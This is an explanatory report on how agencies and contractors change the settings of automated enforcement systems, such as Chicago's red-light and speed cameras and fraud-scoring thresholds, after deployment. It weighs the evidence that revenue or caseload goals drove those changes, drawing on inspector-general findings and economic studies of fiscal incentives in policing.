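# How operators change automated enforcement and decision systems after deployment to meet revenue and caseload goals

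## What can be changed in an automated decision system after it goes live

In 2014, Chicago told the new contractor running its red-light cameras to accept violations recorded with a yellow light of 2.9 seconds. The previous contractor had rejected any with a yellow light under 3.0 seconds. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014), the city changed the standard for processing recordings but not the timing of the signals.

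Automated decision systems turn a measurement or a record about a person into an official act, such as a fine, a debt notice, a refusal to pay for treatment or a recommendation to detain. Much of the argument about such a system happens before launch, over whether to buy it and how accurate it is, but the operator can still change its settings once it is in use. Settings are anything adjustable that affects who gets flagged or penalised, and changing them in a system already in use is called retuning. The operator is the public agency or contractor that runs the system day to day. A vendor is a company that supplies or runs the system under contract, so a vendor can also be the operator.

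Operators routinely retune these systems, often for good reason. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, advises public bodies in *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) to keep optimising their algorithms and to investigate the right number of risky cases to save the most money. It also advises them to reduce the number of correct payments that staff check unnecessarily. A changed setting therefore does not by itself show that an operator acted improperly, but it merits closer attention when the operator had a revenue or caseload goal and the change helped to meet it.

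### The steps of a case

A case begins with a measurement, such as the speed of a car, or with a data match, which compares two sets of records, such as declared income and tax data. The settings at this step determine what enters the system. Chicago's cameras recorded a vehicle only if it approached at or above a trigger speed, which was 15 mph under the old contractor, Redflex, and 13 mph under its successor, Xerox. The city and Xerox told the inspector general that the two figures were functionally equivalent because Xerox used radar and Redflex used wire loops under the road. A different trigger speed therefore does not always change which vehicles are recorded. In a data match, the equivalent settings include how closely two names must agree and the period over which the operator compares two incomes.

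Many systems combine the data they hold on a person into a score meant to estimate how likely it is that a claim is fraudulent or that a defendant will fail to appear in court. An operator can change which facts count toward the score and how much weight each carries. A simple speed camera uses the measured speed instead of a separate score.

Operators can also change the threshold, the value of the measurement or score at which the system acts. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), a paper on risk assessment under tight resources, applies several threshold rules to the scores from one fixed predictive model and describes the choice among them as "rarely neutral". An operator can truthfully tell overseers that the model is the same one that passed its tests, even when a new threshold has doubled the flag rate (the share of all cases handled that the system flags).

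An agency may never set its threshold as a number. *Aequitas* (2018), which presents a toolkit for auditing such systems for bias, points out that public bodies can often act on only a limited number of cases, so they rank everyone by score and take the top *k*. The threshold is then the *k*-th person's score, and the actual setting is *k*. If the agency hires twenty more investigators, *k* goes up and the threshold comes down. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) distinguishes thresholds based only on predictive performance, which don't change with staffing, from thresholds that match staff capacity. Where the threshold depends on capacity, changing the staffing budget changes the threshold too, even if nobody setting the budget realizes it.

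After the threshold is applied, some systems have a human reviewer who confirms or overrides the recommendation. The operator can change the rules the reviewer applies, the time allowed for each case, and whether the review happens at all. In Chicago, the camera contractor's staff compared photographs and video with written business rules, and then IBM, under a separate contract, checked the same evidence again, for roughly 500,000 potential violations a year. The camera contracts also set the minimum share of accepted recordings that had to be good enough to support a citation, at 85% for Redflex and 90% for Xerox, and let the city deduct money if the contractor fell short. The operator can also change this percentage, and raising it gives the contractor's reviewers a reason to drop doubtful cases. The 2.9-second rule was applied during review, so a driver watching the lights could not have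 noticed it.

The penalty can also be changed, including its size, whether a warning comes first, and whether the notice goes out without anyone's signature. For appeals, the operator or the legislature sets the deadline, who has to prove what, and the standard of proof. Chicago's hearing officers, for example, decided whether a violation was "more likely than not". Between 2007 and 2013 the city issued about 4.1 million red-light citations. Vehicle owners contested 4.6% of them, and hearing officers found the owner not liable in 9.6% of the contested cases. This overturn rate, the share of contested decisions reversed on review or appeal, is a poor guide to the accuracy of uncontested citations, because people who pay without contesting may differ from those who contest. At the time of the 2014 review, neither of the two city departments responsible was examining hearing outcomes for signs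 of problems in the programme.

An operator who wants more penalties can therefore change any of several steps, and a check on one step will miss a change to another. For example, testing the cameras would not have revealed a new rule for reviewers.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged or penalised. A false negative is a case the system should have flagged but did not. In an invented example, an agency pays 10,000 benefit claims, of which 500 contain an overpayment and 9,500 are correct. Its system gives each claim a score from 0 to 100.

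| Score at which the system flags | Claims flagged | Overpayments caught | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 350 | 650 | 150 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 450 | 2,550 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches 150 more overpayments and wrongly flags 550 more people, or between three and four for each extra overpayment caught. Lowering it further to 40 catches another 100 and wrongly flags another 1,900, or 19 for each. The ratio worsens as the threshold falls because most overpayments are near the top of the ranking, and the people further down are mostly honest.

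Only a better score can reduce both false positives and false negatives. Moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other, and no technical fact determines which trade-off is right. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper on risk scores in decisions such as pre-trial detention, calls thresholds "value-laden" because a decision-maker's choice of threshold reflects how bad they think each error is. A formula can give the best threshold only after someone has decided how much weight to give each error.

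The table also supports two accurate but very different descriptions of the same setting. At a threshold of 60, the system wrongly flags 650 of the 9,500 correct claims, or about 7%, but those 650 make up 65% of all flagged claims. An agency defending its system will tend to quote the 7%, and a claimants' group the 65%.

An extra penalty is not necessarily a false positive. At one Chicago intersection, the trigger speed fell from 15 mph to as low as 5 mph for some weeks in 2011, and the city issued 1,618 citations that it would not otherwise have issued. The inspector general noted that these may well have been for real violations, since a car can run a red light at 7 mph. False negatives are also failures. At another intersection, a broken detector in the right-turn lane may have let as many as 45,444 violations go undetected over four and a half years. The inspector general criticised the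 city for this too, reasoning that the programme existed for safety.

### Faults, drift and announced policy

A jump in penalties is usually the first sign of retuning, but it can also come from a fault, where the equipment does not do what its settings prescribe. On English motorways and major roads with variable speed limits, a delay between the signs and the cameras led some cameras to record drivers as speeding after the limit had changed, according to National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). The government-owned company counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million on the affected roads. The problem dated from an equipment upgrade in 2019, and although it harmed drivers, there is no sign that anyone chose the delay.

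When an operator understands a fault and leaves it in place, it has made a decision about who gets penalised, and from that date the fault deserves the same scrutiny as a setting. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes the independent review of the affair, which found that the company first knew of an issue in January 2025, eleven months before the public announcement. The review blamed wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, slow progress, and a lack of ownership. These findings don't support the idea that anyone kept the fault running for the fines.

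A fault can also make normal operation look like the anomaly. The Chicago intersection with the broken detector first drew attention because of sudden spikes in tickets. The city's transport department worked out that the spikes came on the few days when the detector was working. After Xerox installed its own equipment there, the daily count settled at about the level of the old spikes.

Drift is a change in the incoming cases while the settings and equipment stay the same. The flag rate can change without anyone adjusting the system because traffic grows, incomes become less regular, or a new kind of claim appears. If the system flags the top *k* cases, the flag rate may hardly change, and the threshold moves instead. In Chicago, city officials first suggested that heavier traffic could explain spikes in tickets. The inspector general tested this by calculating violations per 1,000 vehicles,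 which should have stayed roughly flat if traffic were the cause. That rate rose sharply. At one site, the spike probably did come from conditions on the road, because a pole carrying traffic signals was damaged there in August 2012. On the day of the repair, the camera recorded 33 violations before the crew finished and one afterwards.

An openly announced policy change can involve the same setting as a quiet one and have a far bigger effect. Chicago's speed cameras used to issue tickets at 10 mph over the limit. The mayor's 2021 budget lowered that to 6 mph, with a warning for the first offence and a $35 ticket after that. The City Council approved the budget in November 2020, as NBC Chicago's *Chicago to Issue Speed Camera Tickets* reported, and the lower threshold took effect the following March. WBEZ (2024) found just over 27,000 violations in February 2021 and more than 326,000 in March,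 a twelvefold rise that the handful of extra cameras cannot account for. ProPublica reported a projection of $40 million to $45 million in revenue for one year. Announcing the change, which came in a budget, did not remove the revenue motive, but it let drivers slow down and let council members argue about the policy, which they later did.

A quiet change is one that the operator makes without telling the people affected or without telling the overseer, which may be a council, a court, an auditor, or the agency that awarded the contract. "Quiet" refers only to the lack of notice, not to the operator's intent. Operators sometimes have a respectable reason for not giving notice. Most of the British government's fraud-detection tools had not complied with its mandatory standard for publishing information about algorithms, and officials told the National Audit Office that it was hard to publish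 details without helping fraudsters evade the tools. That argument has some force against telling the public where a threshold lies, but much less against telling an auditor, who would not use the information to commit fraud.

### Three questions for each case

The questions of what was changed, who gained, and what links the gain to the change need separate answers, because there can be excellent evidence for one and almost none for another.

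In 2011, the trigger speed changed on some of Chicago's traffic enforcement equipment. According to the system's own data, it ticketed cars moving at 5 mph on one approach to one intersection for about seven weeks. The city collected the fines, while Redflex received flat fees for installing and maintaining the cameras, not pay that rose with the number of tickets. At $100 a ticket, the city gained at most about $160,000, in a programme that brought in over $520 million between late 2003 and September 2014.

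Almost no evidence links the lower trigger speed to a revenue goal. A Redflex technician did a routine check midway through the seven weeks and noted no problem with the trigger speed. No surviving record shows who lowered it, who put it back, or whether anyone knew. The inspector general found no evidence of intent but could not rule it out, because Redflex had kept some maintenance records on computers at the intersections and Xerox had wiped the drives to reuse the machines. The lower speed may also have been a fault rather than an adjustment someone made.

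Even if the records had survived and showed that an employee lowered the trigger on purpose, they would not prove that revenue was the motive. A city that keeps its fines has the same incentive every month, including the months when it changes nothing, so the incentive alone cannot explain why a setting changed when it did. The operator might have had other reasons, such as a crash at the junction, new equipment or an auditor's complaint about missed violations. Inferring motive from gain alone would implicate every operator who tightened a rule, including those who were right to do so.

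The strongest evidence that an operator changed a system to meet a revenue or caseload goal is a document from the time in which the people who made the change give money or case numbers as the reason. Timing can also suggest a link if the operator changed the setting soon after a new savings target (a sum that a programme is budgeted to recover or not pay out) and nothing else had changed. So can a pattern of many adjustments that all favour the operator, or a refusal to reverse a change after learning that it penalises the wrong people. These last three kinds of evidence are circumstantial, and each can have an innocent explanation. Missing records neither prove a link nor rule one out, but an operator that kept no change log (a dated record of each change with its author and reason) is responsible for any suspicion that remains.

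## How a revenue or caseload goal moves a threshold

A standing incentive predicts which way an operator would want to move a setting, and simple algebra shows how far, but the incentive cannot explain why the operator changed the setting in a particular month.

### The public's threshold and the operator's

Suppose a system gives each case a probability *p* of being a true case, such as a real overpayment or a real violation. Acting on a true case brings the public a benefit *b*. Acting on a false one does harm *h*, mostly to the person wrongly penalised. On average, then, acting on a case is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*, which is zero or more when

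*p* ≥ *h* / (*h* + *b*)

If *b* is 100 and *h* is 300, the public's threshold is 300/400, or 0.75. One wrong penalty does as much harm as three correct ones do good, so the system should issue a penalty only when it is at least 75% likely to be correct.

The operator does the same sum with different numbers. It may value only a share α of the benefit and bear only a share β of the harm, and it may earn an amount *r* for every case it flags, right or wrong. Flagging a case is then worth *p*α*b* − (1 − *p*)β*h* + *r* to the operator, which is zero or more when

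*p* ≥ (β*h* − *r*) / (α*b* + β*h*)

An operator that values the benefit in full (α = 1), bears a tenth of the harm (β = 0.1) and earns 20 per flagged case has a threshold of (30 − 20)/(100 + 30), or about 0.08. A person at that threshold is twelve times as likely to be a false positive as a true case. The operator breaks even by flagging them, but the public loses about 269 on average for each such case.

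Most of the fall in the threshold comes from the low β, not the fee. The threshold is 0.23 with β at 0.1 and no fee, but 0.70 with the fee and β at 1. The fee matters most when the operator bears little of the harm. Once *r* reaches β*h*, which is 30 here, the threshold falls to zero and the operator gains by flagging everybody.

An operator often bears little of the harm from its errors because it is penalized only if somebody notices them. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2021) models a police officer who earns a bonus for every case that ends in punishment and risks a reprimand for punishing the innocent. The expected reprimand is the penalty multiplied by the chance that anyone reviews the case. That chance was small in Chicago, where owners contested fewer than one in twenty red-light citations.

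An operator can choose the right threshold without feeling the full benefit and the full harm. If α equals β and *r* is zero, the shares cancel and the threshold is 0.75 again. The threshold can also be too high. An operator that bears all the harm of its mistakes but values only a tenth of the benefit has a threshold of 0.97 and lets nearly every real case go. A fee of 67.5 per case would bring the threshold back to 0.75, so pay per case can sometimes correct a bias. But whoever set that fee would need to know α and β, which are both hard to measure.

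### Why average accuracy hides the damage

This example has 10,000 cases whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the same values of *b*, *h*, α, β and *r* as before. The figures are approximate.

| Threshold | Cases flagged | True cases | False positives | Share of flags that are right | Net value to the public | Net value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2,500 | 2,188 | 312 | 88% | +125,000 | +259,000 |
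| 0.08 | 9,230 | 4,970 | 4,260 | 54% | −781,000 | +554,000 |

The operator more than doubles its gain by moving to the lower threshold, and it can still truthfully report that most of its flags (54%) are right. That average includes all the strong cases the system would have flagged at the higher threshold. Of the 6,730 added cases, 41% are true, but of those just above the new threshold, only about one in thirteen is. The benefit claims in the previous section followed the same pattern. To judge whether the threshold is too low, an overseer should therefore ask how accurate the flags are in the lowest band of scores that still triggers action.

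The clearance rate (the share of crimes that end with someone punished) is another familiar measure that can mislead in the same way. In Adamson and Rentschler's model, stronger incentives can raise the clearance rate while crime and wrongful punishments also rise. Wrongful punishments are harder to count than clearances because most go unseen.

### Quotas as thresholds

A caseload quota works like the staffing limits described earlier. The agency acts on the *q* highest scores out of *N*, and nobody has to choose an error rate. If the probabilities are spread evenly, as in the table, the threshold is 1 − *q*/*N*. A quota of 2,500 out of 10,000 gives 0.75, and 5,000 gives 0.5. The threshold doesn't depend on *b* or *h*. A manager who doubles the quota from 2,500 to 5,000 is accepting cases with even odds, probably without having thought about it in those terms.

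Quotas also work badly when fraud falls, because the number of flags stays the same. Suppose fraud halves, so that the probabilities now run from 0 to 0.5. A quota of 2,500 still produces 2,500 flags, but the threshold drops to 0.375. The public's threshold of 0.75 would produce no flags.

Police forces have long had such targets. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Reason Foundation, a US think tank, 37% of officers said their department had a formal or informal quota for arrests or tickets. Banning quotas seems to do little. Research on bans in Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee found minimal evidence that officers wrote fewer citations afterwards, and the monthly number rose slightly. One possible reason is that a ban doesn't change whatever made managers want a quota.

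### Which term each form of pay or target changes

| Form of goal or pay | Term it changes | What happens to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Keeps *r* at zero for the party that receives the fee | No direct change, though a low β can still pull it down |
| Fee per case | Raises *r* by the same amount for every case | Falls for all cases |
| Share of savings | Makes *r* grow with the sum at stake | Falls furthest for the most expensive cases |
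| Savings target | Makes *r* high while the operator is short of the target and low once it is met | Falls when receipts run behind |
| Caseload quota | Replaces the formula with the *q*-th score | Falls as *q* rises |

A flat fee removes the incentive only for whoever receives the fee. Flat fees in Chicago kept Redflex's *r* at zero but not the city's, so it matters which of them controls the setting. A flat-fee vendor may also have a hidden *r* if it expects the client to drop the contract when ticket numbers fall.

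Critics of camera contracts object most to a fee per case. PIRG's *Caution*, a consumer group's report on red-light cameras, lists contracts that give the vendor a share of the revenue from each ticket among the most problematic. Local authorities typically have to approve each ticket, which puts a check on the vendor, but a city that shares in the revenue also earns its own *r* on each ticket.

Under a share-of-savings contract, the operator keeps a percentage of whatever it recovers or declines to pay. At 10%, it earns 20 for refusing a claim for 200 and 30 for refusing a claim for 300. In the worked example, earning 30 is enough to lower the threshold to zero. The operator therefore has the most reason to refuse the largest claims on weak grounds, unless the harm it bears rises as fast as the payment. The risk contracts of EviCore, a company that reviews treatment requests for US health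 insurers, raise this problem. The effect on the threshold depends heavily on what the contract counts as a saving. If it rewards only correct refusals, the payment adds to the value of true cases and not to *r*. A reward of 20 for correct cases alone gives a threshold of 0.20, compared with 0.08 when the operator earns it on every case.

Under a savings target, such as the one in the business case behind the Dutch checks on childcare benefits, the value of an extra case depends on how close the operator is to the target. An operator comfortably ahead has little reason to lower its threshold to catch more cases, but one that is behind in the last quarter may value each extra case highly. A threshold that drops late in the financial year would fit that pattern.

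### Evidence from police officers

Fines are a modest source of money for most local governments but a large one for a few. Makowsky and Graham (2021) report that in 2012 fines and forfeitures equalled 7.4% of police and court spending in the middle fifth of US counties, and roughly half of that spending in the top 5%.

The clearest evidence of a moving threshold concerns officers who choose between a ticket and a warning. Massachusetts towns keep half the money from speeding fines, but they can't raise property taxes beyond a legal limit unless voters agree. In *Political Economy at Any Speed*, Makowsky and Stratmann (2007) analysed speeding stops across the state, excluding Boston, over two months in 2001. Allowing for the driver's speed and other characteristics, they found that a driver was 28% more likely to be fined in a town where voters had refused a tax rise. Local officers were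 also harder on people from elsewhere. They found no evidence that a town's circumstances affected the decisions of state troopers, who work for the state, which makes it harder to explain the result by worse driving in towns short of money.

*More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2008) compared each of 338 towns with itself over 21 months and found that financial trouble led to more tickets. Officers lowered their threshold by fining drivers whom they would otherwise have let off with a warning. They did not stop more out-of-town drivers. The evidence is thinner than the sample size suggests, since voters rejected a tax rise in only 18 of the towns. When voters approved a small rise, officers wrote fewer tickets, which the researchers had not predicted.

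Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, found a similar response in North Carolina counties between 1990 and 2003. Officers issued significantly more tickets in the year after revenue fell. They estimated that when revenue was falling, a 10% steeper decline raised the growth rate of tickets by 6.4%. The number of tickets did not fall when revenue recovered.

The relevant *r* is what the enforcing body actually keeps, which may be less than the law allows. US police can keep much of the property they seize in drug cases, but the county that funds them can respond by cutting their budget. Baicker and Jacobson (2004), in *Finders Keepers*, found that counties cut police funding by roughly a dollar for every dollar police seized through the federal programme, although the estimates became less certain once the analysis allowed for separate trends in each state. Seizures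 under state law brought smaller cuts. Where state law let police keep ten percentage points more, they seized about 19 cents more per resident, and a further 9 cents in states where counties took little back. These effects are large, since state-law seizures averaged only $1.14 per resident. But the state-law data came from five states whose sharing rules did not change during the study, so other differences between those states could explain part of the gap.

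Money can also change who gets punished. Makowsky and colleagues (2019) found in *To Serve and Collect* that arrests and seizures rose with local deficits where officials could more easily keep the proceeds, but white people's arrests for drugs and drunk driving did not change with deficits. By contrast, some research on traffic stops, described in LSE's *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (2023), finds that police under fiscal stress ticket wealthier, white drivers, who may be more likely to pay. Both patterns are consistent with officers looking for revenue, which comes from different people depending on whether police are seizing property or collecting fines.

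Most of this research counts tickets or arrests, and those counts can mislead. The number of speeding tickets is the number of speeders multiplied by the chance of catching each one. If police double that chance and half the speeders stop speeding, the number of tickets stays the same. *False Proxies for Enforcement Distortions in "Policing for Profit" Research* presents a model in which such counts generally have no meaningful relationship to what enforcers do or why. This objection applies less to the first Massachusetts study, because it compares drivers whom police had already stopped and accounts for their speed.

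Harvey (2020), in *Fiscal Incentives in Law Enforcement*, avoided the problem by looking at accidents as well as tickets. From 1999 the Canadian province of Saskatchewan kept all the fines its contracted police issued in towns with fewer than 500 residents, but only a quarter in towns at or just above that size. Towns just above the line had about three more accidents a year, on a base of four, but the number of tickets did not jump there. Before the rule began, accidents did not jump at that population either. Harvey concludes that police put more effort into the towns where the province kept everything, and that drivers there slowed down. The payment deadline, which is also a setting, was about 14 days shorter in these smaller towns, and 6% of payments there were late instead of 3%. The towns were small, so the exact size of the accident effect is uncertain, but the sharp cut-off makes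 this the strongest of these studies on whether money was the cause.

### What changes when a camera replaces the officer

None of these studies tests whether a budget shortfall leads the operator of an automated system to change its threshold, but *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) describes such a threshold in detail. In Říčany, a town outside Prague, cameras measure every car's average speed, and the local police chose to ticket only drivers going at least 14 km/h over the limit. No law set that figure, and nobody published it. Of 26 million rides, 0.3% reached the threshold, while even among cars that never got a ticket, about 13% of rides broke the limit. Lowering the threshold to the limit would therefore have produced roughly forty times as many tickets, at least until drivers reacted, an increase that human officers could not process at the roadside.

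Drivers do react, however. After a first ticket, a car's share of speeding rides fell by a third and its chance of another ticket fell by 70%. An operator that lowered its threshold to raise revenue would lose some of the gain as drivers slowed down. Dušek and Traxler did not examine whether revenue influenced the choice of 14 km/h.

The response may be stronger with automated systems than with officers. Each ticket takes an officer's time and perhaps a day in court, which works against *r*, while an extra automated notice takes almost no work unless a person has to review it. But the response may also be weaker, because an officer can choose at each stop to be lenient with locals and strict with strangers, while a single camera threshold normally applies to the town's own voters too. Somebody also has to decide to change the threshold, which may leave a record. The studies of officers do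 not show which effect is larger, and an average across hundreds of towns cannot show why a particular operator changed a particular setting.

Evidence from Italy suggests that elections restrain the collection of fines, but only slightly. Bracco (2017), in *A Fine Collection*, studied municipal budgets from 1998 to 2015, which combine fines from cameras with those from police and traffic wardens. In the year of a mayoral election and the year before it, municipalities collected about 18 cents less per resident, compared with an average of about €7. They may also have issued fewer fines, but that estimate was too imprecise to tell.

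### When the public wants a lower threshold

The public may want a lower threshold regardless of what the operator earns from it. The threshold the public would choose depends on *b* and *h*, and people disagree about both. If a correct ticket prevents injuries and a wrong one leads to a small fine and a few hours of annoyance, the right threshold could be very low. The research on revenue gives this argument some support. In the second Massachusetts study, every 100 extra tickets, many of them written because towns needed money, were associated with about 14 fewer crashes. In Saskatchewan, too, the roads were safer where the province had more to gain. An operator may therefore lower a threshold for money and still improve safety, so its motive alone does not show that the new threshold was wrong.

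Lowering a threshold is easier to defend on public-interest grounds for speed cameras than for benefit checks. A camera with a lower trigger speed still mostly catches people who were speeding, although penalising the additional drivers brings less benefit because they were speeding by less. As the threshold on a fraud score falls, the additional people it flags are increasingly likely to have done nothing wrong.

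An overseer can test the defence by working out what values the threshold implies. A threshold of 0.08 serves the public only if a correct flag does about twelve times as much good as a wrong one does harm. An operator that believes this should be willing to say so, and the overseer can then ask whether the people affected would agree.

A better test is to find a case where the financial incentive changed but the public's interest did not. The state troopers in Massachusetts and the population line in Saskatchewan allow this kind of comparison, and a new contract or a new rule on who keeps the fines could allow it for an automated system. Revenue is the better explanation if the threshold changes with the incentive while accident or fraud rates stay steady, and safety is the better explanation if the threshold changes with accident rates and stays the same when the money goes to someone else.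 In North Carolina, ticketing rose in bad years, which fits a revenue motive, but it did not fall in good ones. That second finding is ambiguous, because a county may have kept writing tickets to keep the income or because it had found that stricter enforcement worked.

An operator's response to evidence of error also helps show whether it sincerely weighs the harm. If it does, it will want to know how many of the weakest cases are wrong, and will raise the threshold if too many are. Penalizing the operator for errors need not weaken enforcement. *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025) reports an experiment in which stronger reprimands for false punishment reduced false positives without changing the amount of crime.

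## Changing the trigger: red-light and speed cameras

The settings of Chicago's traffic cameras changed at least five times between 2011 and 2021. Three of the changes produced more tickets and two produced fewer, so Chicago is a better test of whether revenue motivates such changes than a place where every change moved ticket numbers in the same direction.

### How a red-light camera decides

A red-light camera has to pick out cars that look unlikely to stop. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, if the detector measures a car at or above the trigger speed as the signal changes from yellow to red, the system takes two photographs and saves 12 seconds of video. It also records the car's speed, the length of the preceding yellow light, and how long the light had been red (the "time into red").

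The trigger speed filters out cars that are slowing to a stop. With a lower trigger speed, the system also records cars creeping up to the line. Some of these stop, and others turn right without stopping, which is also a violation in Chicago.

Under the vendor's review rules, the first photograph had to show the front tyres behind the stop line, and the second had to show the rear tyres past it. A car that crossed the line but went no further got no citation, and neither did emergency vehicles, funeral processions or cars with unreadable plates. During the second review, IBM's staff typed in the number plate again, and the city mailed a citation to the registered owner only if both reviews found a violation.

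| Setting | Values in Chicago | Effect of the stricter value |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger speed | 15 mph with loops, but as low as 5 mph at one approach in 2011; 13 mph with radar | Records slower cars |
| Shortest recorded yellow accepted | 3.0 seconds, then 2.9 for part of 2014, then 3.0 again | Accepts more of the cars already recorded |
| Grace period after the light turns red | 0.1 second, then 0.3 from 2017 | Tickets drivers who were only just late |
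| Speed-camera threshold | 10 mph over the limit, then 6 from March 2021 | Tickets slower speeders |

The length of the yellow light is a setting in the traffic signal. The camera measures the yellow but cannot change it, and the vendors' staff could not open the signal cabinets without help from city staff. Each signal has a conflict monitor, a safety device that switches every direction to flashing red if the yellow falls below 2.7 seconds.

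### How long a yellow light should last

Engineers calculate the yellow interval from the distance a car needs to stop. On level ground, a driver travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during the reaction time *t*, and another *v*²/2*a* while braking at a rate *a*. A driver who is closer to the line than that when the light turns yellow cannot stop comfortably, and so needs enough yellow to reach the line. Covering the distance at speed *v* takes *t* + *v*/2*a*. With a correction for slope, the formula is

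*y* = *t* + *v* / (2*a* + 2*Gg*)

where *G* is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 ft/s²) and *g* is the slope as a fraction, positive uphill and negative downhill. The usual assumptions are a reaction time of one second and braking at 10 ft/s². At 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, a level road needs 1 + 44/20, or 3.2 seconds. A 3% downhill slope raises that to 3.4 seconds.

Chicago doesn't use the formula. It sets the yellow at 3 seconds where the limit is 30 mph or lower and 4 seconds where it is 35 mph or higher, according to the City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Enforcement*.

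The answer depends on which speed goes into the formula. Engineers recommend the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below, which they often estimate by adding 7 mph to the limit. Using that method, WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* calculated that one intersection with a 30 mph limit needs a 3.7-second yellow light. The same method gives 4.1 seconds for a 35 mph limit, so the city's rule falls short mainly on slower streets.

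A driver doing 37 mph needs about 201 feet to stop comfortably but covers only 163 feet during a three-second yellow. Anyone between those two distances from the line when the light turns yellow has to brake hard, speed up, or cross as much as 0.7 seconds after the light turns red. For a driver doing exactly 30 mph, the gap between the two distances is only about 9 feet, and the driver crosses at most 0.2 seconds late. A short yellow therefore regularly causes drivers to run the light by a few tenths of a second, and the camera's settings determine whether it records a violation.

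WBEZ cited a 2012 survey of more than 200 transport agencies. Only 6% set their yellows the way Chicago does, while almost 40% used the formula. The city partly makes up for its short yellows with a long all-red interval, during which every direction has a red light. At the intersection WBEZ measured, this interval lasted one or two seconds, but a similar formula called for about half a second. The city could therefore have moved half a second from the all-red interval to the yellow. Davey Warren, a former federal transport engineer, told WBEZ that the timing was probably safe but that the city was "basically entrapping drivers into running red lights".

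The City of Chicago says that the three-second yellow is several decades old and that it changed no signal timings when the cameras arrived. If so, the city did not choose short yellows to raise fine revenue, although it has kept them since the cameras began bringing $100 fines. In Florida, by contrast, anger about camera tickets led to a review. The state's transport department found that its yellows did not follow the engineering formulas either, and ordered longer ones.

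### The trigger speed at 119th and Halsted

The low trigger speed that added 1,618 citations in 2011 was on the southbound approach to 119th and Halsted streets. Redflex's contracts required it to check the daily data for anomalies but didn't define an anomaly, and the city had no record of ever asking for the results. Each month, the city's transport department looked only at the ten cameras with the most citations and the ten with the fewest, and concentrated on those with low activity. Its staff told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that they saw their job as keeping the cameras running, not checking their accuracy.

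That kind of oversight is more likely to catch a camera that issues too few tickets than one that issues too many. A city seeking revenue might design its checks this way, but so might a department that saw cameras only as equipment to maintain.

The broken detector at the Kimball-Lincoln-McCormick intersection is harder to reconcile with a revenue motive. Redflex's equipment recorded 4 violations a day there, and Xerox's recorded 32. The inspector general multiplied the difference by 1,623 days to reach the estimate of 45,444 missed violations. At $100 per violation, the city lost about $4.5 million, or 28 times the most it could have gained from the low trigger speed. Redflex's technicians did not test that lane in their monthly checks, so they probably knew that the detector was broken. Redflex charged flat monthly fees, so it had little to gain from fixing the detector.

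These two sites and the one with the damaged signal pole account for only three of the twelve intersections where the *Chicago Tribune* had found unexplained spikes, and nobody has explained the other nine. The inspector general had ruled out heavier traffic, and recorded events rose along with citations during the spikes, so the increase probably began when the cameras recorded the cars, before anyone reviewed the recordings. The newspaper counted more than 13,000 questionable tickets at the twelve sites, and the city wrote to about 16,000 recipients offering a new review.

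### The 2.9-second rule

The city introduced the 2.9-second rule after Xerox took over the cameras, which the company ran alone from 24 February 2014. On 22 September the city told Xerox to stop processing violations with yellow lights under 3.0 seconds while it reconsidered the rule. By late October it had permanently restored the old standard, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's Statement to City Council Committee on Pedestrian and Traffic Safety* (2014).

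In those roughly seven months, the city issued 77,000 tickets that it would previously have rejected, worth $7.7 million in fines. Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014) attributes the count to the *Tribune*.

The city lowered the threshold for ticketing and did not shorten its yellow lights, but many accounts get this wrong. CBS News' *Chicago's traffic lights make drivers see red faster* attributed the money to a change in how long a yellow light takes to turn red. The full headline of ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets* also gives shorter yellow lights as the cause, although the article correctly describes the lower threshold. Signals set to 3 seconds sometimes run a few hundredths of a second short because of fluctuations in the electrical supply. Xerox also cut off the extra decimals instead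 of rounding, so a yellow of 2.999 seconds appeared in its records as 2.9.

Shorter yellow lights would have caused more drivers to run red lights and added some danger, but the new standard affected only drivers who had already entered on red. Joseph Ferguson, the inspector general, said in a television interview that "those folks were all pretty much still breaking the law". Streetsblog Chicago went further and argued that the old standard had been a loophole that let tens of thousands of drivers escape a fine because of a flicker in the power supply.

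The city justified 2.9 seconds by citing an equipment standard that allows a signal's timing to deviate from its set value by up to a tenth of a second. This describes the hardware accurately, but the standard is for judging whether a signal is working properly. It does not determine whether the driver or the city should get the benefit of the doubt when a yellow runs short. Under Redflex, the driver got the benefit. The tolerance was the same when Xerox took over, so it cannot explain why the city changed its policy.

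Some of the city's hearing officers disagreed with the new standard and dismissed tickets where the yellow light lasted less than 3.0 seconds. The city's Law Department then contacted the hearings department to arrange training on yellow times, but the training had not been scheduled by the October review. Nobody had published the new standard, and the inspector general advised the city to return to 3.0 seconds or document the lower figure publicly.

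The city clearly gained from the change, but Xerox did not, because it was paid a flat rate per camera. The evidence that money motivated the decision is weak. No known document gives revenue as the reason, and Ferguson said his office had seen no evidence of intent to do anything "nefarious or unfair". The change of vendor is a plausible innocent explanation for the timing, because the city and Xerox had to agree on a new rulebook anyway. The city backed down once the tickets drew attention, which is as consistent with an honest mistake as with an attempt to raise money.

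### A longer grace period

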